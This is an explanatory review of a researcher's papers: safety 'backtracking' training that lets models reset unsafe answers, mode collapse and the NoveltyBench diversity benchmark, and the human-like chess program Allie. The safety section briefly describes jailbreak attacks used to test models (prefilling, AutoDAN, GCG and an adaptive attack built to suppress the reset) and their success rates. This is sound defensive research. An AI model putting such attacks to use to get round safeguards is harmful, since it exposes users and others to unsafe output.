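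SFT introduced the behaviour. For each harmful request *x*, the researchers had a safe answer *y⁺* and an unsafe one *y⁻*. They cut the unsafe answer short at random points until a safety classifier, Meta's Llama Guard 2, judged the fragment unsafe. They then trained the model to minimise

L(θ) = −E[log p_θ(RESET, y⁺ | x, prefix(y⁻))] − E[log p_θ(y⁺ | x)]

where θ stands for the model's weights. The first term teaches the model to reset and answer safely when it finds itself partway through an unsafe answer. The second is ordinary training on safe answers. The unsafe fragment appears only as something the model reads, so the training doesn't make the model more likely to write it.

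After SFT alone, Llama-3-8B used RESET in only 0.2% of its answers on the safety tests, and Gemma-2-2B, a smaller model from Google, in 2.4%. Adding DPO raised these rates to 49.9% and 60.6%, respectively. DPO used two kinds of training pair. In one, the preferred answer began unsafely, reset and became safe, while the rejected answer stayed unsafe. In the other, the preferred answer was safe throughout, while the rejected one abandoned a safe start and became unsafe.

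The researchers compared these models with baselines trained on the same data without backtracking. The ordinary safety test had 1,033 harmful prompts. They also tried four attacks: prefilling, where the attacker writes the start of the answer; AutoDAN and GCG, which search automatically for prompts that produce unsafe answers; and an adaptive version of GCG also designed to suppress RESET. The last column gives the MT-Bench score, which measures helpfulness on a ten-point scale. All other figures are percentages of unsafe answers.

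| Model after SFT and DPO | Ordinary test | Prefilling | AutoDAN | GCG | Adaptive attack | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, baseline | 5.2 | 85.0 | 84.0 | 62.5 | 73.0 | 6.68 |
| Llama-3-8B, backtracking | 1.5 | 2.6 | 37.0 | 16.5 | 21.0 | 7.12 |
| Gemma-2-2B, baseline | 10.8 | 50.4 | 82.0 | 77.0 | 82.0 | 5.20 |
| Gemma-2-2B, backtracking | 6.1 | 11.6 | 60.0 | 32.0 | 27.5 | 4.96 |

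The paper's abstract reports that backtracking cut Llama's rate of unsafe answers from 6.1% to 1.5%, making it four times safer. In the detailed results, Llama's baseline is 5.2%, and 6.1% is Gemma's score with backtracking, so the abstract's figure looks like a slip. With the 5.2% baseline, the improvement is about three and a half times, which is still large. A more serious concern is that Llama Guard 2 was used both to help build the training data and to grade the answers, so the models may partly have learned to avoid what that classifier flags.

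Helpfulness rose for Llama and fell slightly for Gemma. Resetting caused a modest slowdown. On the safety prompts, where Llama reset about half the time, users waited about a second longer for the first useful token, and the system delivered about 12% fewer useful tokens per second. Making RESET slightly less likely removed most of this slowdown with little loss of safety. The models almost never reset on ordinary requests.

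The results under attack are arguably more impressive than those on the ordinary test, particularly against prefilling attacks, which the method is well suited to counter. But AutoDAN still succeeded 37% of the time against Llama, and the researchers considered all the models far from robust enough.

### Deleting less than the whole answer

Sel, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BSAFE*, argued that resetting is poorly suited to problems that appear late in a long answer, such as one offensive comment in pages of good code. Zhang's model can produce RESET at any point, but doing so discards everything written so far, which makes more sense when the right response is a refusal. BSAFE instead trains the model to copy out the offending passage, write a replacement and continue. When attackers supplied the beginning of a harmful answer, BSAFE models gave unsafe continuations in 5% to 6.3% of cases,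 compared with 61% to 77% for ordinary instruction-tuned models.

Copying out the bad passage is wasteful. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up first presented at NeurIPS in 2025, instead has the model output only the type of problem and the number of tokens to delete. The service removes that many tokens from what the user sees, and the model continues its answer. To train the model to do this, the researchers inserted harmful passages into good answers, so they knew exactly where each deletion should begin and end.

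They then trained the model on its own answers using reinforcement learning, with another language model as the judge. A safe answer or a successful correction earned a reward of +1, while an unnecessary deletion scored −0.5. An unsafe answer scored −1 if the model didn't try to correct it and −0.2 if it tried and failed, so the penalties favoured attempting a correction.

The method cut unsafe answers from Llama 3 8B from 27% to 1% on a set of harmful requests, while scores on four tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed. Supervised training on the same kind of data had only reduced unsafe answers to 16%, consistent with Zhang's finding that imitation was not enough. In a separate test, preventing the model from backtracking in the middle of an answer raised its failure rate from 1% to 7%, which supports the case for late corrections. The method also resisted Zhang's adaptive attack,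 which had success rates of 4.7% and 4.3% on two sets of prompts. But Sel and colleagues did not include Zhang's full reset in their main comparisons, so their results can't separate the benefit of deleting less text from that of the different training.

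## Varied answers and humanlike chess, 2024–2025

Alongside his security research, Zhang studied mode collapse, a language model's tendency to give nearly the same answer each time when many answers would be acceptable. For example, a chatbot asked for a joke five times may tell the same one with small changes, whereas five people would probably each tell a different one. This repetition makes models less useful for brainstorming and for writing artificial datasets. Zhang also built Allie, a chess program meant to play like people at every skill level.

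### Training a model to choose at random

*Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models* (2024), by Zhang, Schwarzschild, Carlini, Ippolito and Zico Kolter, began with requests for which the ideal variety of answers is easy to define. It appeared at the first Conference on Language Modeling (COLM).

When the researchers asked for a random number from one to ten, more than 60% of Llama-2-13B-chat's answers were five. None of the three models they tested produced all ten numbers in 1,000 attempts. Asked for a random first name, Mistral-7B-Instruct gave Avery 40 times more often than US population figures imply. Google's Gemma-7B gave Anya about 40% of the time, though the name did not appear in the researchers' sample of American babies born in 2022. The researchers sampled from the models' unaltered probabilities, so a cautious sampling setting did not cause the repetition.

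Their remedy was a form of supervised fine-tuning in which each prompt has many correct answers. For a prompt *x* with a set *T* of valid answers, training minimises

L(θ) = −Σ_{y∈T} p*(y | x) log p_θ(y | x)

where p* is how often answer *y* should come up and p_θ is the probability the model gives it. In the number task, every p* is 1/10. A model that puts nearly all its probability on five pays a heavy penalty for the other nine numbers, and the loss is lowest when each has a probability of exactly 10%. In general, the loss equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, so minimising it pulls p_θ towards p*. The method also requires that no valid answer be the beginning of another. Since "1" begins "10", the model needs an end marker to make the two equally likely.

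After this training, all three models produced the ten numbers almost equally often. For names, the researchers used 200 real names as targets. Llama-2 produced 490 different names in 1,000 attempts, up from 129 before the training, compared with 714 in a real sample. Most of the model's answers were not among the 200 target names.

The effect also carried over to subjects left out of training. The team trained models on five of six kinds of task (names, African countries, fruits, dates, numbers and occupations) and tested them on the sixth. Variety rose in every case, although for countries and fruits it stayed well below what direct training achieved. The researchers could think of only 17 occupations beginning with "A", and models not trained on occupations came up with others, such as aromatherapist.

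A harder test was to write 1,000 fictional biographies. Untuned Llama-2 made 966 of the subjects women, gave 764 of them the birth year 1985 and named 284 of them Evelyn. After training on the six short tasks, none of which involved biographies, it still made 762 of the subjects women, but only 211 were born in 1985 and 11 were named Evelyn. Training on 210 balanced sets of personal details reduced the number of women to 487. Scores on MT-Bench, the helpfulness test, barely changed.

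Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, later gave a theoretical reason to expect this kind of training to work. They measure variety by the probability C that two independent answers to the same prompt coincide, and prove that

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p‖q)

where *p* is the target distribution and *q* the model's. The right-hand side depends only on the quantity that Zhang's loss reduces, so a model close enough to the target must also have about the right amount of variety. In their experiments, fine-tuning on enough human answers brought four models close to the human level on three large opinion surveys. On programming problems some models started out too varied, and fine-tuning corrected that too.

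Zhang's method needs a list of valid answers and a target frequency for each. Nobody can write such a list for poems or short stories, so making them more varied first requires another way to measure variety.

### NoveltyBench

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025), presented at COLM that year, tests models on such requests. Zhang proposed evaluating models on more than their most likely answer and ran the experiments, with support from an OpenAI Superalignment Fellowship.

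The benchmark has 1,100 prompts. The researchers wrote 100 of them, covering random choices, factual questions with many right answers ("List a capital city in Africa"), creative writing and matters of opinion. They took the other 1,000 from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, using GPT-4o to select requests that allow different answers.

Counting different answers requires a rule for when two are the same. The researchers treat two answers as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names therefore count as one. They labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule and used 1,000 of them to train a classifier, again based on DeBERTa. The classifier compares each new answer with one random member of each existing group, and an answer that matches none of them starts a new group.

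Suppose a model suggests a name for a dog ten times, and answers "Max" seven times, "Luna" twice and "Rex" once. It has given three distinct answers. A second score, utility, also takes account of quality and of the user's limited patience:

utility_k = (1 − p)/(1 − p^k) · Σᵢ p^(i−1) · new(i) · uᵢ

In this formula, *k* is the number of answers, uᵢ is the quality of answer *i*, which a separate model rates from 1 to 10, and new(i) is 1 if the answer differs from all earlier ones and 0 otherwise. The patience *p* is the chance that the user asks for another answer, which the researchers set at 0.8. If every dog name has a quality of 8, with "Luna" first appearing third and "Rex" sixth, the utility is about 3.5. Ten different names of the same quality would score 8.

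The team tested 20 models, with ten answers per prompt. These are 14 of them, with the largest model in each family first:

| Model | Distinct answers out of 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.25 | 3.93 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.49 | 2.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.24 | 3.76 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.10 | 3.24 |
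| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.65 | 3.11 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 2.25 | 2.64 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.81 | 3.17 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1.94 | 2.50 |

Larger models in a family often gave less varied answers, most clearly in Gemma 2, though GPT-4o was more varied than GPT-4o mini and the largest Llama was more varied than the 70B version. Variety alone is also a poor guide to usefulness. Llama 3.2 1B gave the most distinct answers, but their quality was so low that its utility fell below GPT-4o mini's.

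The classifier is the weakest part of the measurement. The paper reports its accuracy on 100 held-out pairs as 79% in the main text and 71% in the appendix, so small differences between models mean little. The counts seem reproducible. A December 2025 rerun in Inspect Evals, a collection of tests maintained by the UK government's AI evaluators, gave a count of 2.62 for GPT-4o mini. The leaderboard on NoveltyBench's website listed every distinct count exactly one higher than the paper, but the rerun supports the paper's figures.

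Eight of the paper's authors each answered the 100 handwritten prompts as a human comparison, and their combined answers were more varied than those of most of the leading models. The researchers regard this as a low estimate of human variety because all eight worked or studied at one university. But the eight knew what the benchmark was for, which could have made their answers more varied than usual.

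Rewording the prompt or telling the model to give novel answers increased variety only slightly. Keeping the earlier answers in the conversation and asking for a different one worked much better, and made the answers from Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro about as varied as the human group's. These models could produce other answers but rarely did so unprompted. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that variety isn't always desirable. A single person asked repeatedly for the best car will keep naming the same one, and a medical chatbot should probably be consistent.

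### How later work measured sameness

NoveltyBench compares each model's answers only with that model's other answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) also compared answers across more than 70 models. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 real requests, and scored how similar each pair was in meaning, with 1 for identical. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same motto word for word. These results suggest that asking several chatbots is a poor substitute for asking several people.

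Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that much of this similarity comes from answering the same question. Even pairs that expressed different ideas scored above 0.8 for similarity 20% to 32% of the time. Jiang's pairs scored that high two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues also reject the claim that metaphors for time fall into two clusters, "river" and "weaver". In Jiang's data, 90.2% of the answers used a river, 3.3% used weaving, and the rest used many rarer images, though this correction does little to make the models look more original. The lack of human answers to the same requests is a more serious gap, because people also compare time to a river. NoveltyBench does include a small human comparison.

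Schaeffer's team found that prompts asking for unusual imagery raised several measures of variety but did not clearly increase the number of distinct ideas. This is consistent with NoveltyBench, where such instructions had only a weak effect. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) supports the other half of Zhang's finding, concluding from about 1.1 million poems by 16 models that models can write varied poems but usually don't.

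Originality in a single answer is different from variety across answers. In *AlienBench* (2026), all ten models tested described alien creatures less like life on Earth than the average human participant's, but a model could do this even if it described the same creature every time.

The most informative recent scores on Zhang's benchmark come from Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*. GRPO is a common form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and training favours those that beat the group's average reward. Developers sometimes add a bonus for being different from the rest of the group. With two answers of quality q₁ and q₂ at distance *d* from each other, and a bonus of weight λ, the signal for the first answer is

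A₁ = ½(q₁ − q₂)(1 + λd)

If the two answers are equally good, this is zero whether they are identical or completely different. The bonus therefore does not reward variety, and a larger λ only strengthens the preference for the better answer.

Qwen3.5-9B gave 4.33 distinct answers out of ten before training and 2.65 after training with this flawed bonus. Gao's corrected method, which credits each answer with what it adds to the whole group, gave 4.56. One prompt, much like one of Zhang's from 2024, asked for a random prime below 50. The model trained with the flawed bonus answered 23 seven times out of ten, while the corrected one named six different primes. Gao's test used 400 prompts, so these scores are only roughly comparable with those in the table, but they suggest that mode collapse persisted in late 2026 and that the details of post-training can make it much worse.

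### Allie, a chess program that plays like people

The best chess programs are far stronger than any human, and weakening them tends to make their play feel unnatural. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) set out to match human players instead of beating them. Their program, Allie, learned only from human games. The paper appeared at ICLR in 2025.

Allie works like a language model, with chess moves as its tokens. The researchers started from GPT-2's weights and trained on 91 million blitz games from the website Lichess. In blitz, each player usually has three to five minutes for the whole game. At each point in a game, the model predicts the next move (including resignation), how many seconds a person would think about it, and who will win.

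The model also receives both players' Elo ratings. Elo is a scale of playing strength on which the difference between two ratings gives the expected result. Equal players should each score 50%, and a player rated 200 points higher should score about 76%. The researchers represented a rating *k* as a blend of two learned tokens, one for a weak player at 500 and one for a strong player at 3000:

e_k = γ e_weak + (1 − γ) e_strong, where γ = (3000 − k)/2500

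This let Allie learn from all levels at once, without needing many games at every exact rating.

On games it had not seen, Allie's preferred move matched the human's 55.7% of the time, compared with 51.6% for Maia, an earlier program that also learned from human games. Allie's predicted thinking times correlated with the real ones at 0.70. It resigned in 86.4% of the positions where the human did, and in 0.1% of those where the human played on.

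Imitation alone made Allie too weak against experts, so the researchers added search, in which the program explores possible continuations before it moves. They set the number of continuations by

N = ⌊c · t⌋

where *t* is the predicted human thinking time and *c* is a constant that gives an average of 50. Allie therefore searches more in positions where a person would stop to think.

The researchers then had Maia and several versions of Allie play 7,483 games against 2,412 people on Lichess. They grouped opponents by rating and measured the gap, in Elo points, between each program's performance and its opponents' average rating.

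| Program | Average gap | Largest gap | Performance against 1100-rated players | Performance against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia | 146 | 336 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, no search | 127 | 351 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, fixed search | 80 | 166 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie, adaptive search | 49 | 95 | 1196 | 2528 |

A gap of 49 points gives the stronger side an expected score of about 57%, close to an even game. The comparison with fixed search is the most convincing part, since both versions did the same amount of search on average and differed only in where they used it. But adaptive search did little to make Allie's moves more human. Both versions matched human moves 55.9% of the time, barely more than Allie did without search. Adaptive search also left Allie almost 100 points too strong for 1100-rated players.

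The players knew they were facing a bot, so it is still unknown whether Allie could pass for a person. Many liked it, but they complained of late-game blunders and of long pauses when only one move made sense.

In the university's August 2025 release, *Meet Allie, the AI-powered chess bot*, Zhang said beginners were the reason for the project. He had learned chess during the pandemic, ranked in the bottom 10% or 20% of online players, and found that for beginners "it's not interesting or instructive to play against chess bots". According to Carnegie Mellon, he believes that training future AI systems to ponder complex problems could produce better agents for therapy, education and medicine. The paper makes a related suggestion about helping people oversee AI systems more capable than themselves.

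The chess experiments test neither idea. Allie learned from millions of records of how long people thought, in a game with a clear winner, and therapy has no comparable data or measure of success. The experiments do give good evidence that, in blitz chess, predicted human thinking time is a useful guide to where a program should use more computation.

Allie has been available to play on Lichess since May 2024. Its code repository, *Allie the Chess Bot*, now directs users to a second version under Zhang's own account, and describes it as faster, significantly better and able to play at all time controls. The original learned only from blitz games because people play most online games at fast speeds.
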